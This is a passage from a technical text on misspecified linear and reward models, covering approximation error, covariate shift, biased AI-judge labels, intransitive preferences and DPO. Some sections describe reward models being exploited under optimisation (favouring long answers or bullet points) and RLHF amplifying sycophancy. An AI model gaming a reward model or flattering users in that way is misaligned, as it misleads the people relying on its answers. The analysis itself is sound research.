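The average squared error of a fitted β̂ on a new example is then

E[(Y − ⟨β̂, X⟩)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[m(X)²] + (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β*).

The terms, from left to right, are the noise, the approximation error and the estimation error, which earlier sections called the excess error. The cross terms vanish because the noise averages to zero at each input and m(X) is uncorrelated with every feature.

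Suppose the noise variance of a rating is 1, the approximation error is 0.2 and the estimation error is 0.05. The prediction error is their sum, 1.25. With ten times as many ratings it falls to about 1.205, but no number of ratings brings it below 1.2. Only a better set of features can reduce the approximation error, whether it comes from a curve in the true relation or from an omitted feature.

### How fast the estimation error shrinks

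The formula for the coefficient error still holds:

β̂ − β* = Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/n)(ε₁X₁ + … + εₙXₙ).

But each εᵢ now contains m(Xᵢ) as well as noise, so it no longer averages to zero at each input. The product εᵢXᵢ still averages to zero over all inputs, so the sum behaves like a sum of independent errors. In a large sample we can replace Σ̂ with Σ, which gives an expected estimation error of about

E[(Y − ⟨β*, X⟩)²‖Σ^(−1/2)X‖²]/n.

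The factor ‖Σ^(−1/2)X‖² is the squared length of the rescaled input. It averages d, and in a large sample it is about n times the input's leverage. If the squared misses are unrelated to leverage, the formula reduces to d/n times the average squared miss, so the approximation error adds to the noise variance. This was the case in the section on compressed features, where the omitted part of the score was independent of the features in the fit. With a curved relation, the largest misses often occur at inputs with high leverage, which makes the error larger.

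Mourtada's Proposition 3 turns the approximation into an upper bound. It assumes that

- the inputs satisfy the small-ball condition from the section on new inputs, with constants C and α;
- for some κ, E[⟨θ, X⟩⁴] ≤ κ·E[⟨θ, X⟩²]² in every direction θ, which limits how heavy the tails of the inputs can be;
- the quantity χ = E[E[ε² | X]²‖Σ^(−1/2)X‖⁴]/d² is finite;
- n is at least max(96, 6d)/α.

The expected estimation error of OLS is then at most

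E[(Y − ⟨β*, X⟩)²‖Σ^(−1/2)X‖²]/n + 276C′²√(κχ)·(d/n)^(3/2),

where C′ = 3C⁴e^(1 + 9/α). The second term shrinks faster than the first. If the average squared miss is at most σ² at every input, counting both noise and misfit, the first term is at most σ²d/n. OLS is then minimax to leading order even though the model is wrong.

However, the constant 276C′² is at least 1.2 trillion. We would need more than 10²⁶ examples per feature to bring the bound within 10% of σ²d/n in this case, so the theorem establishes the rate but is no help in deciding how many ratings to collect.

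Lecué and Mendelson also obtain a bound of order d/n for a wrong model, without assuming the small-ball condition. They need only the limit on fourth moments of the inputs and a finite fourth moment of ε, so their result also covers yes-or-no features that aren't too rare.

Curvature adds error only when the inputs are random, because the best line for the sample then varies from one sample to the next. At fixed inputs, as in Kakade's result, a curved relation doesn't change the expected excess error.

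### A cubic relation without noise

Take the cubic relation from the first section and remove the noise, so that Y = X³ exactly, with X standard normal and a single coefficient for the slope. The best slope is still 3 and the approximation error is still 6. To leading order, the estimation error is 1/n times

E[(X³ − 3X)²X²] = E[X⁸] − 6E[X⁶] + 9E[X⁴] = 105 − 90 + 27 = 42.

The true error is 42/n, even though the labels contain no noise. That is seven times the 6/n that someone would expect if they mistook the residuals for noise and estimated σ² as 6.

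For normal inputs we can also calculate the exact expected error, which is 36/(n + 2) + (6n − 216)/((n + 4)(n + 6)).

| Examples (n) | Classical formula, 6/n | Leading term, 42/n | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The line differs from the curve by 2 at x = 1 and by 18 at x = 3, where the leverage is also nine times as high. Fewer than 5% of inputs lie more than 2 from zero, but they contribute 96% of the 42. The fitted slope therefore depends mostly on how many extreme inputs the sample contains.

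We need about 840 examples to bring the estimation error down to 0.05, whereas the classical formula gives 120. Even then, the total prediction error is 6.05.

Misfit can also make the classical formula overestimate the error. Suppose the label is always 5, x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and we fit a line through the origin. The best slope is 3, so the line is 2 too low at x = 1 and 1 too high at x = 2. The average squared miss is 2.5, so the classical formula gives an error of 2.5/n. But the larger miss is at x = 1, which has less leverage, so the leading term of the actual error is only 1.6/n.

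### Sandwich standard errors

The same calculation gives standard errors for the coefficients that don't rely on the linear model. In a large sample, the covariance matrix of β̂ is approximately

Σ⁻¹ · E[ε²XXᵀ] · Σ⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because the middle matrix sits between two copies of Σ⁻¹. To estimate it, we replace Σ with Σ̂ and the middle matrix with the sample average of eᵢ²XᵢXᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the residual of example i. The square roots of the estimate's diagonal entries are the sandwich standard errors. The classical formula, σ̂²Σ̂⁻¹/n, assumes that the size of the misses is unrelated to the features.

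In the cubic example with 1,000 inputs, the classical standard error of the slope is about 0.08, while the sandwich estimate is about 0.20. A classical 95% confidence interval contains the best slope, 3, in only about 54% of large samples. The sandwich formula also corrects for noise whose variance differs between inputs.

Even a correct standard error measures only the uncertainty about the best slope, not how well the line describes the curve. In small samples, the standard error also tends to be too low because high-leverage examples pull the fit toward their own labels, which shrinks their residuals. With ordinary noise of equal variance, an example with leverage 0.5 has an expected squared residual of half the noise variance. The sample may also lack the extreme inputs that cause most of the error.

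*Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) uses a sandwich variance in its confidence intervals for a nonlinear mean. Its method switches to a modified version when it detects that the unlabelled inputs come from a different distribution.

### Inputs from a different distribution

Suppose we fit the line to standard normal inputs but then use it on inputs with a standard deviation of 2. The relation Y = X³ hasn't changed. The best slope for the new inputs is E[X⁴]/E[X²] = 48/4 = 12, while the slope learned earlier is close to 3. On the new inputs, its excess error is

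(12 − 3)² × 4 = 324.

More training data from the old distribution only brings the slope closer to 3. On the new inputs, the expected excess error is about 330 with 100 examples and 324 with unlimited data. The new inputs also have an approximation error of 384, so the total prediction error with unlimited data is 708, compared with 6 on the old inputs.

If the relation is linear, the same shift adds much less error. With noise variance σ² and one coefficient, the large-sample error rises from σ²/n to 4σ²/n, because the new inputs have four times the variance. The shift raises only the variance of the predictions, so the error still goes to zero as n grows. When the relation is not linear, the shift also changes which linear fit is best.

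*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) draws the same distinction and describes a remedy, importance weighting, that Shimodaira proposed in 2000. This method multiplies each training example's squared error by the ratio of the new input density to the old one. The weighted fit then estimates the best line for the new inputs.

This works only if the training data contain enough of the inputs that matter after the shift. In the cubic example, on average one of 1,000 training inputs is more than 3.29 away from zero, compared with 10% of the new inputs. Those 10% account for about three quarters of E[X⁴], which determines the best slope. The weights also have infinite variance here, as they do whenever the variance of the new inputs is at least twice that of the training inputs.

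### Small misfit can grow under a shift

The cubic is an extreme case because the line's error grows without limit. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) assume instead that some candidate function is within ε of the truth at every input, and that no input becomes more than C times as common after the shift. Even with unlimited data, least squares can then have a squared error of almost Cε² on the new inputs, although that candidate's squared error is at most ε².

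The construction has two candidates. Suppose ε = 0.1, C = 25, and the true mean is zero everywhere. The first candidate predicts 0.1 at every input, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96% of training inputs but off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Its training error is just under 0.01, so least squares chooses it. If the new inputs all come from that 4%, its error rises to almost 0.25.

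Amortila and colleagues avoid this with disagreement-based regression. It compares each pair of candidates only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, such as 3ε, and selects the candidate whose worst comparison is best. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 leaves only the problematic 4% of inputs, where the first candidate is clearly better. Amortila and colleagues prove that in general the error due to misfit stays of order ε², and the method needs no knowledge of the new distribution.

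The proof covers a finite set of candidate functions with bounded values. Amortila and colleagues expect they can relax these restrictions, but they don't offer the method as a ready replacement for OLS with thousands of coefficients.

### Bounded data and nonlinear predictors

Even without a shift, the rate d/n depends on the conditions on the inputs. Boundedness alone isn't enough for a method that returns a linear predictor. Shamir (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss*, considers inputs of length at most 1, labels between −A and A, and coefficient vectors of length at most B, where B is at least 2A. For every such method, some distribution of the data gives an expected excess error of at least a constant times

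min{A², (B² + dA²)/n, AB/√n}.

In large samples the middle term is the smallest. The B²/n part is present even with a single feature, so the error depends on the allowed size of the coefficients as well as their number. If the coefficients can be arbitrarily large, no sample size is enough to guarantee a small error.

Shamir proves this part by constructing two distributions that are hard to tell apart. For example, suppose A = 1, B = 10 and n = 1,000. In the first distribution, the label is always 1, and x is 0.1 for 10% of examples and 0 for the rest, so the best slope is 10. The second distribution is the same, except that x is 1 instead of 0.1 in one example out of 3,000. A slope of 10 predicts 10 instead of 1 for those examples, so the best slope falls to 7.74.

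About 72% of samples from the second distribution contain no example with x = 1 and look exactly like samples from the first. If we then choose a slope of 10, the excess error under the second distribution is 0.0068, almost seven times dA²/n. A lower slope reduces this error but increases the error under the first distribution.

Shamir conjectured that least squares with a limit on the length of the coefficient vector matches the lower bound, perhaps up to logarithmic factors. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy disproved this in *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (2020) by constructing bounded data for which the excess error is of order d^(3/2)/n when the limit is of order √d. Most inputs in their example have many nonzero features, but a few have only a small number and high leverage, and least squares overfits those few. With 4,096 features,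 the extra factor of √d is 64, ignoring constants.

A nonlinear predictor can avoid these problems. In the two-distribution example, we know every label lies between −1 and 1, so we can clip the prediction of 10 to 1, which is exactly right. Under the second distribution, the clipped predictor's error is 0.020 lower than the best linear predictor's.

In *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021) prove that if E[Y² | X] is at most A² at every input, least squares with predictions clipped to the range from −A to A has an expected excess error of at most 8A²d/n. They assume nothing else about the inputs or the shape of the relation. For the Forster–Warmuth method, another nonlinear predictor, the upper bound on this error is 2A²d/n.

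For ratings from 1 to 5, we can subtract 3 and set A = 2. With 4,096 features, the bound for clipped least squares guarantees an expected excess error of at most 0.05 with about 2.6 million ratings, and the Forster–Warmuth bound guarantees the same with about 655,000. The formula for a correct linear model with normal inputs and σ² = 1 gave 86,017. The first two numbers are larger because the bounds must hold for every input distribution, and they aren't estimates of how many ratings a particular project needs.

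A predictor can also have low average excess error and still fail often. If it is nonlinear, it may beat the best linear predictor in some samples, and this negative excess error offsets large errors in others. Mourtada and colleagues construct bounded data for which both clipped least squares and Forster–Warmuth have an excess error of order A² in a fixed share of samples. They then build a more complex predictor whose excess error is of order A²(d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. It still requires the limit on E[Y² | X], and they show that no method has a useful guarantee without it.

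### When the learner chooses the inputs

These guarantees apply to the average error over a fixed input distribution. A learner that searches for the best response needs accurate predictions for the responses it chooses, so even a small misfit can cause a large loss.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner that can ask for the exact reward of any response. They assume that some linear function of d features is within ε of the true reward for every response. Building on work by Du and colleagues, they show that the learner may still have to check almost every response to find one whose reward is within about ε of the best.

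The proof uses a set of responses in which one is good, with a reward of 1, and all the others are bad, with a reward of 0. In a high-dimensional space, a very large number of unit vectors can be almost perpendicular to each other. Each response has one of these vectors as its features, and the inner product of any two is at most ε in size. If we use the good response's feature vector as the coefficients, the linear score is 1 for the good response and between −ε and ε for the rest, so the linear model is accurate to within ε for every response. But checking a bad response always gives 0, which doesn't show which of the remaining responses is good. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.2, there can be about 780 million responses, and a learner needs at least 390 million checks on average to find the good one.

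If we tolerate a larger loss, the search becomes much easier. Lattimore and colleagues choose at most 4d·log(log d) + 16 responses that cover every direction well, fit least squares to their rewards, and pick the response with the highest fitted score. That response's reward is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) below the best.

The factor √d comes from how least squares combines the misfits. Each checked response has a misfit of at most ε, and its effect on the fitted score of another response may be positive or negative. In the worst case, all the effects have the same sign. For a response with features b, they then add up to at most

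ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b),

where G is the weighted average of the checked responses' feature products, as Σ is for a training distribution. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960, the best choice of weights makes the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b equal to d. The smaller set of checks raises this to at most 2d.

With 4,096 features, the method needs about 34,700 checks and guarantees a loss of at most 183ε. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this guarantee allows a loss of about 0.18 even when ε = 0.001.

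For new inputs from the training distribution, the average squared error is only of order d/n + ε². With unlimited data, the fitted score can differ from the good linear score by ε√d or more on at most 1 in d of these inputs, but optimising against a reward model may find exactly those responses. The same bound applies to a fixed training set if we replace G with Σ, which turns the square root into the coverage factor from the previous section. Where that factor is 100, the error can reach about 100ε however much data we collect.

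Learning from the rewards of its own choices doesn't let the learner escape this limit. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy reward. For T rounds and k actions, Lattimore and colleagues bound the total loss by a constant times

√(dT·log(Tk)) + εT√d·log T.

The average loss per round from the first term falls as 1/√T, but the loss from misfit doesn't fall. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that, for a difficult set of m actions, the average loss per round over the first m − 1 rounds is at least (ε/4)√((d − 1)/(8·log m)). For 4,096 features and a million actions, this bound is about 1.5ε. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) examines whether the learner can avoid the factor √d if the reward depends on only a few features.

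### Checking whether the linear model is adequate

We can look for misfit with a series of checks, starting with those that need no new labels. Two examples, the cubic and a product of two features, show what each check can miss. In the product example, the features X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is X₁X₂. The best linear predictor of this label is zero everywhere, so the approximation error is 1.

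A good first check is to plot the residuals against each feature and against the fitted score. Correlations between the residuals and the features can't reveal a nonlinear relation, because OLS makes them zero for every feature in the fit. Averaging the residuals over narrow ranges of x does reveal the curve in the cubic example, where the averages are about −2 near x = 1 and 2 near x = 2. This check doesn't reveal the product, because its residuals average zero at both values of each feature.

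We can next add nonlinear terms and see whether they reduce the error on ratings that neither fit used. The term X₁X₂ removes all of the product's approximation error. For the cubic, x³ does the same, but x² is uncorrelated with the residual and doesn't help. The check can only detect the shapes we try, and 4,096 features have about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products. We could instead add the square and cube of the fitted score. This takes two coefficients and detects the cubic, but it misses the product, whose fitted score is zero apart from sampling error.

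A lack-of-fit test with repeated labels can detect approximation error without a guess about the shape of the true relation. It compares the noise variance estimated from responses rated twice with the residual estimate, RSS/(n − d), which also includes the approximation error. If the noise is normal with σ² = 1 and the approximation error is 0.2, the gap is easy to see with 1,000 responses rated twice. If the approximation error is 0.05, we need about 7,200 such responses for the gap to reach three standard deviations. The responses rated twice should be a random sample, because otherwise the two estimates may reflect different noise levels. The test can't detect a bias that all raters share, which the next section covers.

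Comparing classical and sandwich standard errors requires no fitting beyond the original regression. For the cubic, the sandwich value is about 2.6 times the classical one. A large difference doesn't prove that the relation is curved, because unequal noise variance has the same effect in a correct linear model. The two can also agree when the relation is not linear. In the product example, every squared miss is 1 and every input has the same expected leverage, so they agree in large samples.

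We can also fit the model to increasingly large parts of the data and plot its error on held-out examples. If we add noise with variance 1 to the cubic, the expected prediction error falls from 7.40 with 100 examples to 7.04 with 1,000, and then levels off at 7. A curve that flattens well above the noise level is a sign of misfit, but we need repeated labels to measure the noise. A slow learning curve, such as the n^(−1/3) rate described earlier, can also look flat. And if the linear model fails only for rare responses, the average error may still be close to the noise level.

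All of these checks use inputs from the training distribution. Suppose ratings rise steadily with length up to 800 words and then fall, and almost no training response is longer than that. A linear fit can pass every check and still give its highest scores to answers of 3,000 words. To detect this, we have to label the kind of inputs we will actually score, such as responses from the language model after it has trained against the reward model. In the cubic example, the average squared error is 708 on inputs with a standard deviation of 2, compared with 6 on the training distribution, so a few dozen new labels would be enough to show the problem. Such a test covers only the shift we sampled, and further training can change the responses again.

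## How biased or inconsistent preference labels break the calculation

The checks in the previous section compare a fitted model with its labels, so they can't reveal an error that all the labels share. If an AI judge scores every long answer half a point too high, a linear model trained on those scores learns to do the same, and training it on more of that judge's labels makes it match the mistake more precisely.

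### A judge with a systematic error

Suppose a judge gives response i the score

Tᵢ = ⟨β* + δ, Xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ.

Here δ is the systematic error in the judge's coefficients, and ξᵢ is independent noise with mean zero and variance τ². Fitting OLS to these scores gives

β̂ − β* = δ + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀξ.

The last term is the usual OLS error, with the judge's noise in place of the raters'. It averages to zero for any set of inputs, so its cross term with δ vanishes when we square the error. For normal features, as Sudjianto and Burakov derive,

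expected excess error = δᵀΣδ + τ²d/(n − d − 1).

The term δᵀΣδ is the judge's mean squared mistake over the input distribution. It doesn't depend on n, so increasing the sample size can't bring the error below it.

A biased judge can still be the better choice if its scores are less noisy than accurate labels. Comparing this error with σ²d/(n − d − 1), we find that the judge's labels win as long as

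n < d + 1 + d(σ² − τ²)/δᵀΣδ.

If d = 4,096, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and δᵀΣδ = 0.02, the crossover comes at 157,697 examples. This value of δᵀΣδ means the judge is typically off by 0.14 points.

This comparison assumes equal numbers of labels, but AI labels are usually much cheaper. About 18,900 of the judge's labels give the same error as 50,000 accurate ones. Matching 150,000 accurate labels takes about 131,000 judge labels, and matching 200,000 takes 1.13 million. With more than 208,897 accurate labels, the error falls below 0.02, which no number of judge labels can match.

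### Why agreement with the judge is not enough

If we test the fitted score on new labels from the same judge, the expected squared error is τ² + τ²d/(n − d − 1). This error does not depend on the bias δ, so the test cannot distinguish an unbiased judge from a badly biased one.

Agreement between the fitted score and the judge only shows that the two are about equally wrong. If the judge's average score is typically 0.14 points from the true score, and the fitted score is typically 0.05 points from the judge's average, then by the triangle inequality the fitted score's typical distance from the true score is between 0.09 and 0.19 points.

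To find the bias, we need accurate labels, possibly many of them. In the example, the floor raises the expected squared error on accurate labels from 1 to 1.02. Even if we know σ² exactly, it takes about 45,000 labels for that gap to reach three standard deviations. Checking a specific suspicion takes far fewer labels. If the judge's only mistake is to overweight length, we can regress the difference between the judge's labels and the accurate ones on length, and about 560 responses with both labels are enough.

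### Mixing accurate and biased labels

When every response has both labels, we can fit OLS to (1 − w)Y + wT, where w is the weight on the judge. Let B stand for δᵀΣδ, C for d/(n − d − 1) and ω for the covariance between the two labels' noise. The expected excess error is

w²B + C[(1 − w)²σ² + w²τ² + 2w(1 − w)ω],

and the best weight, limited to values between 0 and 1, is

w = C(σ² − ω)/(B + C(σ² + τ² − 2ω)).

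The table continues the example with independent noise, so ω = 0.

| Responses | Accurate labels only | Judge only | Best mix | Weight on judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.258 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.68 |
| 157,697 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.50 |
| 500,000 | 0.0083 | 0.0221 | 0.0060 | 0.27 |

Mixing halves the error at the crossover, but the gain is smaller when the two labels share noise. With a correlation of 0.5, the best mix at the crossover has an error of 0.017, compared with 0.013 without shared noise. The best weight depends on the unknown bias, so in practice we would choose it by comparing several weights on accurate labels held out from the fit.

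Sudjianto and Burakov confirmed the formula in simulations with five features. The judge's labels gave a lower error than accurate labels only below about 19 examples. At 27 examples, the formula gives an error of 0.31 for accurate labels, 0.40 for the judge's labels, and 0.20 for the best mix, which gives the judge's labels a weight of 0.42. Adding biased labels to accurate ones can therefore reduce error even when the biased labels are worse on their own.

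### A test on credit card complaints

Sudjianto and Burakov also tested these predictions on 231,521 complaints about credit cards, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The task was to predict whether the company would pay the customer money. They split the complaints by year:

- A logistic regression on words, company and type of issue learned from 37,520 complaints from 2015–2018. It served as the teacher.
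- Two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each learned from 64,000 complaints from 2019–2023. One copy trained on the companies' actual decisions and the other on the teacher's probabilities.
- Complaints from 2024 served for recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies.
- The final test used 10,000 complaints from 2025–2026, of which 16.9% ended in payment.

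In the test, a bank reviews every complaint with a predicted probability above 0.2. An unnecessary review costs 0.2 units and a missed payment costs 0.8. The teacher's cost was 90.0 per 1,000 complaints. The model trained on the teacher's probabilities had nearly the same cost, 89.6, while the model trained on actual decisions had a cost of 82.7, 8% below the teacher's.

The choice of labels mattered more than adapting the language model. A logistic regression on the frozen model's activations, trained on actual decisions, had a cost of 85.4, lower than that of the adapted model that learned from the teacher.

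Recalibration couldn't make up for a poor ranking. Qwen3-30B, a much larger model with no training on complaints, gave an average probability of 51%, three times the true rate. Recalibration reduced its mean squared error from 0.364 to 0.137, still above the teacher's 0.124. Recalibration didn't change the order of the complaints, and the large model ranked a paid complaint above an unpaid one only 73% of the time, compared with 77% for the teacher.

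A worse model can also score better on a calibration check. One check, devised by Alan Turing, averages a forecast's odds against each outcome that occurred. The average should be 1. The model trained on actual decisions was the best in the test, but it scored 1.70 because of a few confident mistakes, while a constant forecast scored 0.99.

The experiment supports the direction the formula predicts, but not its numbers. It used one training run for each small model and only one training size, so it couldn't locate the crossover. The teacher also learned from older complaints, when payment was more common, so its disadvantage isn't due only to bias. And the "accurate" labels are company decisions, so they don't show what customers deserve.

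### When no single reward explains the comparisons

Pairwise labels can also violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that log-odds are differences in reward and therefore add up. If A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 0.8, A must beat C with log-odds of 1.6.

Differences between raters are enough to break this rule. Suppose half the raters give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half choose at random. Over all raters, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often, so the log-odds are 0.80 for each pair. But A beats C only 74% of the time, so the log-odds for that pair are 1.05 instead of 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60.

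A group of raters can produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that cycles also occur when different qualities decide different comparisons.

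Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not show what is wrong with the labels. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because only raters choosing at random would ever put B first. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons in general can't identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

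Errors may also depend on which responses appear together. For example, if raters notice a factual mistake only when the other response contradicts it, no single reward can describe the response that contains the mistake. A bonus for length, by contrast, is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model because it becomes part of the fitted reward.

AI judges can also be biased or inconsistent. In the complaints experiment, Qwen3-30B's average probability of payment was 51% with three outcomes to choose from, but 31% when the two outcomes without payment were combined into one option. Reversing the order of the options changed the answers of an untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B by 0.40 on average. After training with randomly ordered options, the change was about 0.01.

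### What the fit converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the result of fitting a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data. The fit minimises

the average over pairs of KL(true choice probability, fitted choice probability),

where each pair's weight is how often raters compare it. The KL divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model is correct, the fit matches every pair in the data and the weights don't matter. Otherwise it has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights decide the outcome.

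In the cycle of A, B and C, comparing all pairs equally often gives three equal rewards. If we never compare A with C, the fitted model puts A first and predicts that it beats C 80% of the time, when it actually does so only 33% of the time. Leaving out the comparison of A with B instead puts B first, and leaving out B with C puts C first, so whoever chooses the pairs can determine the winner even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

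*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) reports that real comparison data often violate transitivity, and adds a separate cyclic part to the model. Raheja and Pochhi describe another approach, which doesn't use rewards and instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle, that policy picks each response a third of the time.

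A good fit doesn't prove that the reward is right, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The fitted reward is then log(p₊/p₋). A developer can meet this condition by pairing the outputs of a strong and a weak language model. Suppose the strong one uses bullet points in 60% of its answers, the weak one uses them in 20%, and the two don't otherwise differ. Answers with bullet points then get a reward 1.8 higher than answers without them, whether or not the bullet points help the reader.

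### Four responses and a bias toward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies raters who prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. The paper measures this bias by pairing each agreeing response with each correcting one and averaging the log-odds that the agreeing response wins. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this average equals the gap in fitted reward between the two kinds of response. A counterexample in the paper shows that the average and the reward gap can have opposite signs when the model is wrong.

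Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The language model produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Raters choose as follows:

| Pair | How often the first response wins |
|---|---|
| a against b | 49.1% |
| a against c | 41.4% |
| a against d | 12.6% |
| b against c | 35.6% |
| b against d | 98.0% |
| c against d | 5.6% |

These preferences contain a cycle, because b beats d, d beats c and c beats b. The log-odds in favour of agreement average 0.32 when weighted by how often the language model produces each response. The average is positive only because b beats d 98% of the time, as the correcting response wins the other three mixed pairs.

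The fitted rewards are −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d. Correcting responses score 0.07 higher on average than agreeing ones, although the measured bias favours agreement. This happens because b and c are the most common responses, so 47% of the comparisons between different responses are b against c, and c usually wins.

If we sample all six pairs equally often, b gets the highest reward and agreeing responses score about 0.3 higher. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so a developer could conclude that the reward model encourages or discourages flattery depending only on how the pairs were sampled.

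Shapira and colleagues also prove when the measured bias can be relied on. If all true and fitted choice probabilities for mixed pairs lie between q and 1 − q, and the fit's average error in these probabilities is e, their guarantee requires the measured bias to exceed e/(q(1 − q)). In the counterexample, e is 0.17 and q is 0.02, so the threshold is about 8.8, far above the measured bias of 0.32.

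### Direct preference optimisation as a misspecified fit

The choice of pairs can matter even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons and treats

(1/η) · log(new probability/reference probability)

as the reward of a response, where a larger η again means a weaker KL penalty. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. It therefore can't express every reward function, and DPO finds the closest one it can express, again weighting each pair by its frequency.

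Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising θ is the wrong direction because it makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first wins 73% of them, so DPO fits this result by raising θ, which reaches 1 when η = 1. The policy then picks the first response 67% of the time and the best one only 9%, and its average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. This happens even with unlimited, correctly labelled data and every response equally likely under the reference policy.

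Comparing all three pairs equally often moves θ in the right direction. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. A separate reward model that learned all three rewards would avoid the problem, because training the policy on those rewards would lower θ, which raises the average reward. But a reward model with too few features would have the same weakness as DPO.

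Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training response. These numbers may vary only in directions that have no first-order effect on which policy is best, so they can account for the part of the true reward that the language model can't express. When the KL penalty is strong, the method provably comes close to the policy that the true reward would give.

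Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with DPO raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1%. AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO reached 52.0%. AuxDPO did better in both cases, but accuracy on exam questions is only indirect evidence that misspecification caused the difference.

### Biased feedback in rare contexts

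Bias may affect only a small share of prompts. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds that differ only in a share α of contexts. In those contexts, the labels favour the better of two actions with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Everywhere else, the labels are coin flips. If γ is the average reward lost by acting as if we were in the wrong world, the theorem states that any learner with n queries has a worst-case loss of at least

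(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε².

If the share of biased contexts is α = 0.01 and the size of the bias is ε = 0.1, the lower limit is still 0.11γ after 1,000 queries. Reducing it to a tenth of its starting value takes about 2,800 queries. The number of queries needed grows as 1/(αε²), so it doubles when the share of biased contexts is halved and quadruples when the bias is halved.

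Gaikwad then adds a flag that marks the biased contexts. The learner examines contexts until it has found enough flagged ones, requests a label for each of those and takes a majority vote. To bring the loss down to γ/10, it examines about 11,500 contexts on average but needs labels for only 115. The number of contexts still grows as 1/(αε²), so the flag mainly reduces the number of labels needed. If the flag marks only half of the biased contexts, the learner must examine twice as many contexts.

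However, the construction is flawed because the labels have the same distribution whichever action is better, so no number of them can show which one is. Suppose action A is better in one world and B in the other. In the first, the labels favour A with probability ½ + ε. In the second, they favour B with probability ½ − ε, so they again favour A with probability ½ + ε.

The lower bound still holds, but the problem is harder than the bound implies. Knowing where the bias lies helps only if we also know its direction or can get better labels there. If an expert picks the better action 90% of the time, then by the same voting argument, eight expert labels from the flagged contexts are enough, provided that the same correction applies to all of those contexts.

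### More labels or a better model of the labeller

The case for collecting more preference data is that a 4,096-feature fit to existing rating datasets has large estimation errors, and that Gao and colleagues found reward models improve with more comparisons.

Even biased labels can reduce the need for expert ones. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give the example of a student doctor and an experienced doctor. The student's advice is often wrong but still useful if both doctors

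- group patients in the same way,
- draw on the same range of possible advice, and
- change their advice by similar amounts when a patient's condition changes.

If these conditions hold and a few dimensions are enough to describe the possible advice, a model can learn how to represent patients from plentiful student labels. The expert's labels are then needed only to correct the advice for each kind of patient. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues prove that this greatly reduces the number of expert labels needed. But they don't expect crowd workers without medical training to meet the conditions, and they note that even with unlimited labels from the student alone, the model would learn only the student's policy.

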